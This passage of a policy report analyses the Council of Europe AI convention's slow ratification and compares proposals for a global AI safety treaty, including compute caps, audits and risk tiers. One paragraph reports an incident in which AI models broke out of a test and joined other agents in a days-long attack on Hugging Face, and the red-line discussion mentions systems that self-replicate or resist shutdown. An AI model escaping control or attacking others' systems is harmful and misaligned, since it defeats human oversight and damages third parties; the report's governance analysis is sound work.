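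If Hoxtell's civil-society interviewee remembered correctly, American officials thought that a treaty covering national security would keep out governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, because they would not accept the duties. A member of the committee's bureau also told Hoxtell that the Biden administration saw the treaty as a tool in its contest with China. The United States, which had the most influence over the text after the EU, may therefore have wanted something closer to a treaty among democracies than a global one.

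The concession on companies got the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan to sign. None of them had ratified by October 2026, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The concession stays in the text whether or not the United States joins. The best defence is that other governments needed it too, either because they could not get duties on companies through their parliaments or because they had no regulator to enforce them.

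### Signatures and ratifications

| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the UK, the US and the EU | 10 |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | 11 |
| February 2025 | Canada and Japan (both on the 11th), Liechtenstein (27th) | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | 16 |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay | 17 |
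| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | 18 |
| January to June 2026 | Armenia (27 January), North Macedonia (8 May), Albania (15 June) | 21 |

The dates come from Overheid.nl. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) presents the list as evidence of "global reach", and five signatories are from outside the organisation: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. But the pace has slowed from seven signatures in the first year after the opening day to four in the second, all four of them from Council of Europe members.

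The Council of Europe has tried to recruit more widely. Uruguay signed after the negotiating committee made outreach to Latin America and Africa a priority, and Hoxtell reports that Chile, Ecuador, Brazil, Ghana, South Korea and Cameroon were interested in becoming observers. A training course in June 2025 on HUDERIA, the optional risk-assessment method, involved 30 countries and about 100 participants. Free guidance and a ready-made set of principles could help a government with no AI law and few specialists. But the organisation's budget has been tight since it expelled Russia in 2022, and Hoxtell could not establish whether the training would continue. Any Party will also be able to veto an outsider that took no part in the drafting, so his description of the treaty as universally open to accession needs qualifying.

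The EU was the first signatory to ratify the convention, on 15 May 2026, and no other had done so by October. The Commission had proposed ratification in June 2025, and the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

No EU country has signed separately, because the EU signed for all 27. Unless an EU country does, the three ratifications still needed from Council of Europe members will have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed. Hoxtell expected EU states to form the largest bloc of early ratifiers and to shape the Conference of the Parties, but so far the EU is acting as a single Party.

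Switzerland is one of the more promising candidates for ratification, but it also shows why the process is slow. On 12 February 2025, six weeks before signing the treaty, its government announced that it intended to ratify, according to the government's *AI regulation* (2025). It first wants to change Swiss law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. Swissinfo reported that ministries would prepare a draft for public consultation by the end of 2026, and parliament would debate the changes only after that. In February 2026, the government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) also discussed carrying out the treaty through softer measures that it leaves room for, such as voluntary industry commitments, codes of ethics and technical standards.

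Several web pages wrongly state that the treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that it would take effect on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by the UK, France, Norway and others. None of those three countries has ratified it, and France is not a separate signatory. The treaty had only one ratification in October 2026. Even if four more governments had ratified it before the end of that month, the three-month wait means it could not take effect before 1 February 2027.

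### What the EU and Ukraine promised about companies

The declarations on private companies are the first evidence of how the opt-in will work. The EU has committed to apply the treaty through the AI Act to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there, and its declaration adds that other EU laws may contribute. This is a substantial promise because the Act is detailed and carries fines. But whenever the EU amends the Act, it will also change what it does under the treaty. If it relaxes a duty on companies, the other Parties could object only that the remaining rules no longer meet the treaty's general principles.

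Ukraine's choice of unspecified "other appropriate measures" fits its government's 2023 plan, which starts with voluntary tools for companies and leaves a law modelled on the AI Act until later. The government was at war and did not want to burden its technology industry.

Two recruitment firms, one in Lyon and one in Kyiv, might use the same software to reject job applicants. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight once those parts of the Act apply. Even after Ukraine ratifies the treaty, the firm in Kyiv might face only an industry code, and both governments could still be complying with the treaty.

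Norway made the same choice as the EU on the day the treaty opened for signature. The other 18 signatories, including the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan, have not yet declared a choice. The opt-in will have weakened the treaty very little if most of them follow Norway, but if most follow Ukraine, campaigners will have been right that the treaty leaves the main source of risk to each government's discretion.

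### The cybercrime and data-protection conventions

The Council of Europe has already written two technology treaties that spread well beyond Europe, and supporters of the AI convention expect it to do the same. By 2025, the Council's 1981 data-protection treaty, Convention 108, had 55 Parties, made up of all 46 Council members, Russia, and eight other states in Africa and Latin America. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime had about 80 Parties, of which roughly 35 were non-members, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and Brazil.

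Convention 108 and the cybercrime convention both took years to gain Parties outside Europe. Convention 108 entered into force in 1985, more than four years after it opened for signature, and had no Party from outside Europe until Uruguay joined in 2013. The cybercrime convention moved faster. It had the same threshold for entry into force as the AI treaty and reached it in 28 months, and the United States ratified it in 2006.

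The AI convention had one ratification in October 2026, when it was 25 months old. At the same age, Convention 108 also had one and the cybercrime convention had four. To match the cybercrime convention's pace, the AI convention would need four more ratifications by January 2027. Its slow start is normal for a Council of Europe treaty, but it does not yet look like the cybercrime convention, the more successful of the two precedents.

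The comparison is weaker when it comes to why states joined. The cybercrime convention gives police help from other countries in obtaining electronic evidence, through contact points that operate around the clock, so states outside it have a harder time catching criminals. Convention 108 is commercially attractive because EU law requires the Commission to consider membership when it decides whether personal data may flow freely to a country. The AI convention offers guidance, training, some prestige and a seat at the Conference of the Parties. Hoxtell thinks the seat could draw in more states once a few important ones ratify, because the first Parties will write the Conference's rules. That is a real benefit, but probably a smaller one than help with criminal investigations.

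The precedents are better evidence that such treaties can adapt. The cybercrime convention's committee of Parties has issued guidance notes that apply its 2001 text to later problems such as ransomware, without amending it. Hoxtell reports a Council of Europe official's explanation that the convention has lasted because it rests on rights and principles rather than particular technologies. That explanation is incomplete, because the convention also lists specific offences that every Party must make criminal and powers that its police must have. The AI convention has general principles but few duties that concrete. Revising an older treaty is also slow. A protocol to modernise Convention 108 opened for signature in 2018, but in mid-2025 it was still a few short of the 38 ratifications it needed to take effect.

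The cybercrime convention's success also led to a rival, as Russia and other states that disliked it pressed for a UN treaty on the same subject. One of Hoxtell's interviewees saw a general pattern in which a strong regional treaty prompts a weaker one at the UN. Dozens of states signed the UN cybercrime convention in late 2025, but by 2026 only three had ratified it, out of the 40 it needs, according to FIRE's *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*. A treaty open to every state from the start therefore isn't necessarily quicker, which gives some support to the case for building on the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

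### "Expressive hard law"

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, has a less flattering explanation for why so many governments have signed the convention and so few have ratified it. He calls it "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site that summarised his essay in September 2026. The convention is "hard" law because it is a treaty rather than a recommendation or a code of ethics, and "expressive" because, for now, it mainly lets governments express support for regulating AI on the basis of human rights.

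By signing, a government gains a reputation for backing the world's first binding AI treaty, and it does not have to change any domestic law yet. Ratifying adds little to that reputation and takes much more work, because officials have to check existing laws and parliament may have to pass new ones. Ratification also brings the treaty closer to taking effect, when the Conference of the Parties would start work. The Conference cannot punish anyone, but over the years it could build shared expectations about what good AI regulation looks like. A government that treats AI as a matter of industrial strategy and national security may not want that, especially if its competitors have not accepted the same limits.

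Jimoh acknowledges that signatories must already refrain from defeating the treaty's object and purpose, and Portfolio's summary concludes that the treaty has not failed but has not really started either. Reiners, the Eurasia Group analyst, made a different criticism. He said the opt-in means the treaty is not especially binding, despite how its signatories describe it. Four ratifications would answer much of Jimoh's objection but not Reiners's. Reiners also noted that the national-security exclusion leaves Israel, one of the first signatories, free of the treaty's duties when it uses AI to choose targets in Gaza.

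Supporters can make three replies to Jimoh. The simplest is that two years is too early to judge, which the history of Convention 108 supports. Another is that signature has already had practical effects, as Switzerland's legislative work shows. The strongest is that the European Court of Human Rights could draw on the AI treaty even in cases against states that have not ratified it. The Court held in 2008, in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey*, that it may interpret the European Convention on Human Rights in the light of treaties that the state in question has not ratified. One of Hoxtell's interviewees expected the Court to consult the AI treaty's explanatory report as well. Such a ruling could affect all 46 Council of Europe members, including any that signed only for appearances, but it would have no effect in the United States, Canada or Japan.

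The treaty is so new that Jimoh's explanation is hard to distinguish from ordinary delay, but Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein offer a reasonable test. They signed early and belong to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area, so they expect to adopt the AI Act anyway. Ratification should require hardly more of them than it did of the EU. All three are Council of Europe members, so they would supply the three member ratifications the treaty needs, leaving one more to find. If they have still not ratified a year or two after the AI Act applies to them, it will be difficult to attribute the delay to their parliaments' timetables.

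## The case for a new global convention, and the texts proposed

Advocates of a new global convention think the most dangerous AI systems need limits that apply wherever a developer works. They doubt that the Council of Europe convention, a human-rights treaty with a mostly European membership, can provide them. Four more European ratifications would bring it into force, but companies in California and Hangzhou could go on building the same systems.

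### The argument and its weak points

The fullest version of the argument comes from Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Other writers have added to it. Put together, their case runs like this:

1. The worst harms from AI would cross borders.
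2. A country that restrains its own developers pays the whole cost, while every other country shares the added safety.
3. Companies' voluntary promises weaken when their rivals do not make or keep them.
4. Most countries have no leading AI developers, so their laws cannot protect their citizens from systems built elsewhere.
5. States therefore need a common duty that binds them all.

Some AI harms cross borders, but many do not. Cass-Beggs and colleagues plot AI risks on a chart by how far they spread and how severe they are. A wrong diagnosis from medical software harms individual patients, and a national regulator can deal with it. At the other extreme, engineered pathogens and AI systems that escape human control could reach every country, whatever its laws. The best recent evidence is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and joined other AI agents in an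 attack on the technology firm Hugging Face. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, the attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm. The incident shows that AI agents can get from a developer's network into someone else's, but not that they can cause a global disaster, since both companies have their headquarters in the United States and the damage was limited.

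If the case for a treaty rests on harms that no country can contain alone, it supports rules on a short list of extreme risks, and a convention that also covers biased hiring software needs another justification.

The claim about costs describes what economists call free-riding, and a little arithmetic shows where it holds. Suppose that restraint costs a country *c* a year in lost growth and lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe by *p*, and that the catastrophe would cost the country *H*. Rivals may cancel a share *s* of the improvement by building the same system themselves. The country gains from acting alone if

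(1 − s) × p × H > c.

In an invented example, restraint costs a country $10 billion a year and reduces the risk of a $20 trillion loss by one in a thousand. If rivals cancel none of that reduction, restraint is worth $20 billion a year to the country, and the government should go ahead without waiting for a treaty. If rivals cancel three-quarters of it, restraint is worth only $5 billion, and the government should not. For a large country that takes the danger seriously, free-riding is therefore a smaller obstacle than the fear that someone else will build the system anyway. A treaty would help mainly by reducing *s*, which means convincing each government that the others have stopped too. The formula also leaves out the military and commercial rewards of building the system first, which make stopping alone even less attractive.

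The evidence on companies' promises comes largely from insiders. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described a race in which even worried developers fear that a competitor will overtake them if they slow down. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry and wrote that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. Amodei has an interest here, since a rule that binds his rivals would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than a promise that binds only Anthropic. But company policy also shows the pressure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. All of this is a good argument for law but a weaker one for a treaty,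 because a national law would bind every company in that country equally.

Countries without leading developers are less helpless than the argument implies. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and think tank, Aguirre (2026) urged every country to shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. A big market can credibly threaten this, and the EU does something similar when it applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell there, but losing customers in Uruguay would worry a developer much less. Exclusion also works only against products, so it would not protect a hospital in Montevideo from a cyberattack launched from abroad with a model that was never on sale in Uruguay.

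The conclusion that all states need a common binding duty goes further than the steps before it, which support a duty only on the few states that have leading developers or the computing power to attract them. Two or three governments could in principle take on that duty in a private agreement. The usual reason for including all other states is that a developer could otherwise move to a country without limits. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also argue from fairness, since a small number of people in a handful of companies now make decisions that could affect everyone on Earth, and the rest of the world has no say in them. Even if they are right, a two-country agreement next year might do more for the rest of the world than a universal one in 2035.

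### Who is asking for it

Terry Tamminen, who once ran California's Environmental Protection Agency, used the world's experience with climate change to argue for a UN convention on AI in an October opinion article, *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI* (Tamminen, 2026). Climate is a mixed precedent, since the first binding limits on emissions took effect almost 13 years after governments adopted the framework convention on climate change.

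*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have learned to manage. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. The comparison with chemical weapons works better for the chips and data centres that developers need to make the model.

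The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also called for treaties on AI safety, according to Robert Trager, an Oxford AI governance researcher who wrote about the subject in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026. Aguirre's statement belongs only partly on this list, because all its demands are for measures that each country would take under its own law: licensing, liability, market exclusion and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves.

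### The red-lines appeal and its deadline

The largest public campaign began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. It had more than 200 prominent signatories at the launch, according to the OECD's policy website, and by the following summer the campaign claimed over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the campaign.

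The unusual list of signatories includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer, senior Chinese academics and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also signed. His center supports the Council of Europe convention, so at least some people see the two treaties as complementary.

The campaign uses "red line" to mean a specific prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Some red lines would prohibit uses of AI, such as letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or having it impersonate a human without disclosing this. Others would prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or that can keep running after people have lost control and tried to shut them down. The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives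 ten such examples but does not endorse any of them, so that scientists and diplomats can settle the wording. That made the appeal easy to sign but left the hardest part undone, since people who agree that AI should not help anyone build a biological weapon may still disagree about which answers to a biology student's questions amount to help.

The campaign proposes a binding treaty that governments would enforce through national licensing, audits and penalties. An international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance.

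The campaign also set out steps for meeting its deadline. Willing governments would raise the idea in the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. An AI summit in India in February 2026 would endorse some initial red lines, and a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a clear list of them. By December, the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of ministers would announce them. The organisers therefore seem to have hoped for the start of treaty talks by the deadline rather than a finished treaty.

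As far as public records show, by early December 2026 governments had not agreed on a set of red lines or begun negotiating a treaty that would include them. In a summer account of its progress, the campaign lists six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. It reports that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every workshop, but this is weak evidence of independent agreement because the campaign organised the workshops. It also counts US Vice President Vance among the leaders who support binding international limits, though the US government has not adopted that position.

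Two initiatives in the autumn came close to what the campaign wanted. On 21 September, as Aguirre noted, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In November, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a text under which developers would disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

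Talks on autonomous weapons offered the clearest test, because a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control is one of the campaign's ten examples. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), and decisions at those talks require every member state's agreement. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported on 21 November that the talks would continue for two more years. Two days later, the UN Secretary-General was still asking governments for a framework on AI risk, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

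The campaign would answer that the 1997 treaty against landmines also began with a coalition that gave up on consensus and went ahead without the largest military powers. A coalition could do the same for AI, but a treaty on frontier AI would restrain very little if it left out the countries where companies build it. The landmine treaty did a lot of good in countries that had mines in the ground, regardless of what the United States and Russia did. Trager, who had signed the red-lines appeal, wrote on 3 December that there was little hope, for now, of the United States and China accepting a binding treaty on the pace of AI development.

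### CIGI's framework and its nine protocols

No government has backed any of the researchers' drafts as a negotiating proposal, and the drafts vary widely in how much they would require on the first day.

CIGI's proposal is the broadest. Its convention would have a single objective, "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity, divided into three aims. The first is to share the benefits, with possible protocols on access to safe AI tools, on using AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and on distributing the income AI generates. The second is to reduce global risks, with possible protocols on public safety, the concentration of power, extremely persuasive AI systems, and military use. The third is legitimate decision-making, with one protocol on how humanity should make decisions about future AI and another on global reflection about questions such as whether an AI system could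 be sentient.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe all nine as illustrations. The convention itself would set objectives and principles and create a Conference of the Parties. They suggest leaving most other institutions to the protocols so that governments can agree on the main text quickly. When first signed, the convention would therefore oblige its members to do little more than continue discussions.

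They work out only the public-safety protocol in detail, because they think it should come first. Its central duty would require a state, wherever it has effective control, to stop anyone from building or using AI that poses an unacceptable danger to people worldwide, unless the international community has given permission. A state could not excuse itself by saying that a private company was responsible.

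How much regulation a system faces would depend on which of four tiers it falls into:

- **Negligible risk:** no common international rules, though countries may regulate as they like.
- **Manageable risk:** everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence. National authorities may issue it, but they must apply global standards on matters such as outside safety tests and protection against theft.
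- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may develop or run the system.
- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may develop it until adequate safeguards exist.

Suppose a company plans a model that will probably be able to find and exploit flaws in the software of power stations. A scientific commission estimates the risk, using tests of similar models and rough indicators such as the amount of computation used in training. A political council has already decided how much risk belongs in each tier. If the model falls in the manageable tier, the company applies for a licence under standards that an international agency has written. If it falls in the tier above, the company must give up the project, and the joint laboratory may take it on if the council approves. An adjudicator hears disputes between states, and the council can impose sanctions.

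The design separates the scientific question of how dangerous a system is from the political question of how much danger people should accept. This is sensible, but both questions are very hard. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the yearly chance of severe reactor core damage to be below one in 10,000. Core damage at one plant is a regional disaster at worst. If twenty AI models each carried a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a global catastrophe, the combined chance would be about one in 500 every year, which few people would call tolerable. The acceptable level for AI would have to be far lower, and nobody can currently measure risks that small.

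Where scientists disagree about a system, the paper recommends giving weight to the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. Estimates for frontier AI vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, while other researchers consider the idea fanciful. Counting Hubinger's estimate as reasonable could place almost every frontier model in the prohibited tier, but if the council excluded it, the council would be settling the scientific question by choosing which scientists to count.

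The joint laboratory is also in tension with the proposal's own aims. One of the nine protocols is meant to prevent concentrations of power, but the laboratory would be the only place allowed to run the most capable permitted systems. The paper's argument for a single laboratory is that it would have no competitors, and so less reason to cut corners.

One advantage of the four tiers is that governments could agree on them without agreeing on how AI will develop. If progress is slow and safety research goes well, nearly all systems stay in the lower two tiers and the international rules remain light. If capabilities rise quickly and control methods lag behind, more systems move up and the same treaty becomes very restrictive. A government that expects the first outcome might accept the text more readily than a fixed ban, but it might also realise that it was agreeing to restrictions without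 knowing how far they would go.

### One framework or many treaties

Some experts would prefer separate treaties, such as one on autonomous weapons and one on AI and biology. Villalobos and Maas, both researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, call this the traditional method in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* and argue for a framework convention instead.

They had earlier reviewed proposals for international AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. They found that most of the proposals gave little detail on how to write the treaty that would create the institution. Many borrowed an existing body by loose analogy, as in the familiar call for "an IAEA for AI". The nuclear agency depends on particular treaty provisions about materials that inspectors can count, and copying its name does not solve the problem of writing comparable provisions for software.

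Separate treaties each deal with one issue and create no continuing system for handling the next. This is a serious drawback with AI, because the next issue may be one nobody foresaw when the last treaty was negotiated. A framework convention gives governments a standing forum to address it. But with separate treaties, failure to agree on one issue need not block progress on the others. The autonomous-weapons talks have been stuck for years without holding up anything else, and a single convention might have spread the same dispute to every other subject.

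Villalobos and Maas regard many framework conventions as ineffective, so they propose a hybrid. Its main text would have a wide scope but also contain specific duties, with means of carrying them out, on the issues where governments already agree. For instance, the United States and China both accept that humans rather than AI should control nuclear weapons. A hybrid convention could make that a binding rule in its opening articles and leave the joint laboratory and the distribution of income to later protocols.

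This seems better than CIGI's version in one respect, because a hybrid would still achieve something if the protocols were never adopted. But a rule usually changes least on issues where governments already agree. Preventing loss of control may require duties that governments do not agree on at all, and the hybrid would postpone those just as an ordinary framework does. The two proposals also come from overlapping groups of people (Villalobos and Maas thank Cass-Beggs and Clare for comments), so their shared preference for a framework is not quite independent.

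### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and then wrote their own. Two of the three work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. Their proposed treaty addresses only the malicious use and malfunction of advanced general-purpose AI, including loss of control, and leaves out labour markets, inequality and the environment.

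Most of the proposals they reviewed use the same trigger, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. A government can detect and measure computation, because it takes specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, and models with more of it tend to be more capable. The proposals disagree widely about where to draw the line:

| Proposal | Computation at which special rules begin |
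|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 FLOP |
| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP |
| Trager and others | 10^24 FLOP |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10^25 FLOP |

The highest of these figures is 10,000 times the lowest. By the usual rule of thumb, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) would have about 111 billion parameters if its training used 10^25 FLOP, and about 11 billion if it used 10^24. The smaller model could run on one good graphics card. Most of these thresholds are stricter than the EU AI Act's, which is 10^25 FLOP. Several proposals add a second, higher threshold above which only an international laboratory may work, and Tolga Bilge's draft treaty also has an absolute ban at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

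All the compute thresholds would need frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who studied such thresholds, thought they might need review every couple of months, but treaty conferences usually meet once a year.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a developer that crosses the threshold would face three kinds of audit rather than a ban. The first examines the model, for example by testing whether it can deceive people or assist with weapons. The second examines information security, because even a safe model becomes dangerous if criminals steal it and remove its safeguards. The third examines how the company is run, including whether anyone acts on a bad test result. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the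 audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

Work therefore stops only if the auditors find a reason to stop it, which is the condition the treaty's name refers to. A government that doubts the danger gives up relatively little by joining, because it expects the pause never to happen. The treaty also needs fewer new institutions than CIGI's plan, because several countries already have safety institutes. But these have mostly tested models with the developers' consent, and the power to halt a company's main project would go much further.

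Audits are limited in what they can prove. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing AI models is an immature science. A small change in how testers phrase a question can change the result, and testers cannot anticipate every way a system might cause harm. The UK's institute has stated that its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti notes that low scores are also more conclusive than high ones. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology probably cannot help anyone make a weapon, but one that answers them well might still be no help in a laboratory, where the obstacles are often practical.

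A new model might do very well on the institutes' biology questions without anyone knowing whether it would help a real attacker. Righetti would want evidence strong enough to persuade politicians before they stopped anything, such as a controlled trial in which non-experts attempt comparable laboratory work with and without AI. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require the developer to supply positive evidence of safety before continuing. The same audit would therefore lead to a pause under Miotti and Wasil's rule and a product launch under Righetti's. Given the current science, most audits of frontier models will probably be inconclusive, so the burden of proof may matter more to this treaty than the compute threshold does.

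### Hard caps on computation

Other drafters would write a ban into the treaty rather than rely on case-by-case judgement. Miotti (2023) published an early draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* while working at Conjecture, a London AI company. The draft borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The draft sets two computation thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, states must regulate AI systems, and developers must show that they follow rules on matters such as security and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, states must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems for civilian or military purposes. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computation they use. This closes an obvious gap, but experts would argue for years about the definitions it relies on.

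The ban would have been drastic even in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight months before the draft appeared, and outside researchers estimate that its training took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twenty times the cap. Because the ban covers possession and use, with no exception for existing systems, a country that joined would have had to stop its citizens from using GPT-4.

The draft's definitions are also flawed because they count only "single-precision (32-bit)" operations. Developers do most of their training at lower precision because it is faster, so a company's lawyers could argue that most of the computation used to train a very large model does not count towards the limit. A negotiator could fix this with one sentence, but the flaw shows how much a hard numerical limit depends on details that a framework convention does not have to mention.

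Miotti's draft places almost all the duties on states. They must report large concentrations of advanced chips, set up a hotline between leaders, protect whistleblowers and rehearse emergency plans, including plans to stop a training run as it reaches the cap. They must also report anyone they suspect of dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The draft lists no penalties and leaves much of its enforcement to be settled later. Members promise to negotiate in good faith over a new agency that would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that people could build the banned systems safely. Until the agency exists, a yearly conference in Geneva reviews the limits.

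In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a much more developed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* keeps the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and adds monitoring of runs above 10^22. The agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would track AI chips and keep all but small clusters in facilities that the coalition can monitor, and a joint technical body would manage the system. Members could also take protective measures against any state that seemed to be heading for superintelligence, whether or not it had joined.

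The largest change is a ban on some kinds of research. A cap on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years a training run at the cap would achieve what had once taken 32 times as much computation. Miotti's answer was to keep lowering the threshold. MIRI's team would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This deals with the cause, but research is harder to police than chips. A government can find a building full of chips from its electricity use, but developing an algorithm may need only a few people and a whiteboard, so the state would have to watch scientists rather than machines. Many people who would accept a cap on training would probably object to that, including some who fear superintelligence.

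MIRI's team believed its measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

### The texts side by side

The table compares four of these proposals with the Council of Europe convention. It omits Villalobos and Maas, who recommend a design rather than a particular set of rules.

| | Council of Europe convention | CIGI framework and safety protocol | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Miotti's compute cap | MIRI agreement |
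|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Share benefits, reduce global risks, make legitimate decisions | Prevent misuse and malfunction of advanced AI, including loss of control | Stop dangerous AI until people can control it | Prevent the premature creation of superintelligence |
| **Regulated object** | Activities in the lifecycle of AI systems | AI systems, sorted by risk, and the computing power behind them | Large general-purpose models and the companies that train them | Systems above a compute threshold, and any human-level AI | Training runs, AI chips and some research |
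| **Trigger** | Possible interference with rights, democracy or the rule of law | The system's risk tier | A compute threshold for audits; unacceptable risk for a pause | 10^21 FLOP for regulation, 10^24 for a ban | 10^22 FLOP for monitoring, 10^24 for a ban |
| **Duty-holder** | States and the EU | States, which license companies | States, which submit developers to audits | States | States, led by the US and China |
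| **Institution** | Conference of the Parties and national oversight bodies | Council, commission, agency, laboratory and adjudicator | Network of AI safety institutes | Yearly conference; agency to follow | Joint technical body |
| **Sanction** | None of its own | Council may impose sanctions | Pause in development | None listed; suspicions go to the Security Council | Protective measures, also against non-members |

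The Council of Europe convention differs from the other texts mainly in what triggers its duties. They depend on how an AI system might affect people's rights, so they can apply to a modest program that stops someone's housing benefit. The strongest duties in the other texts depend on how powerful or dangerous a model is, and would not cover that program. A state could therefore join both the existing convention and one of the proposed treaties without much duplication. The overlap would be greatest with CIGI's framework, whose aims also include fairness and freedom of thought.

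The proposals for a new convention differ mainly in whether they offer a broad framework that governments fill in later or a narrow treaty with hard limits from the start. If twenty countries, including the United States and China, joined CIGI's framework without its safety protocol, their officials would begin planning a conference and AI laboratories would carry on as before. Miotti's draft would require the same governments to order companies to stop work on the day they joined and withdraw most of the leading models from use.

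The framework is much easier to sign because it asks for little and lets each government imagine the protocols it would like. It also avoids committing the world to a number that may be wrong. But the protocols may come too late or not at all. After the ozone framework, governments took about two and a half years to agree on the first controls, even though they had only a short list of chemicals and a few manufacturers to deal with. If Cass-Beggs and colleagues are right that extreme risks could arrive within a few years, even the ozone timetable, the most favourable precedent, might be too slow.

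A narrow treaty can fail before it takes effect, because no government will accept a ban on its most valuable industry unless it is already convinced of the danger. The treaty also has to set a technical threshold correctly while the technology changes quickly. Miotti's article on revisions requires members to review the threshold every year but provides no way to settle disagreements. If changes required unanimity, as amendments to the Council of Europe convention do, one reluctant government could keep an outdated limit in place while algorithms improved.

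The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the hybrid that Villalobos and Maas recommend both try to avoid this choice. The hybrid includes binding duties in its first text where governments already agree, so it can go no further than they will accept today. Under the conditional treaty, governments would accept a procedure now and its consequences later. A government that thinks frontier AI is safe and one that thinks it is deadly could both sign, each expecting the audits to confirm its view. They would find out how much they had agreed on when the institutes first tried to stop a developer.

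## The case for cooperation without a new treaty

A new AI treaty would probably take years to negotiate and ratify. The Council of Europe convention is still not in force more than four years after negotiations began. But governments and companies can agree on a voluntary text in months. G7 leaders met AI executives at their summit in Évian in June 2026, and on 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

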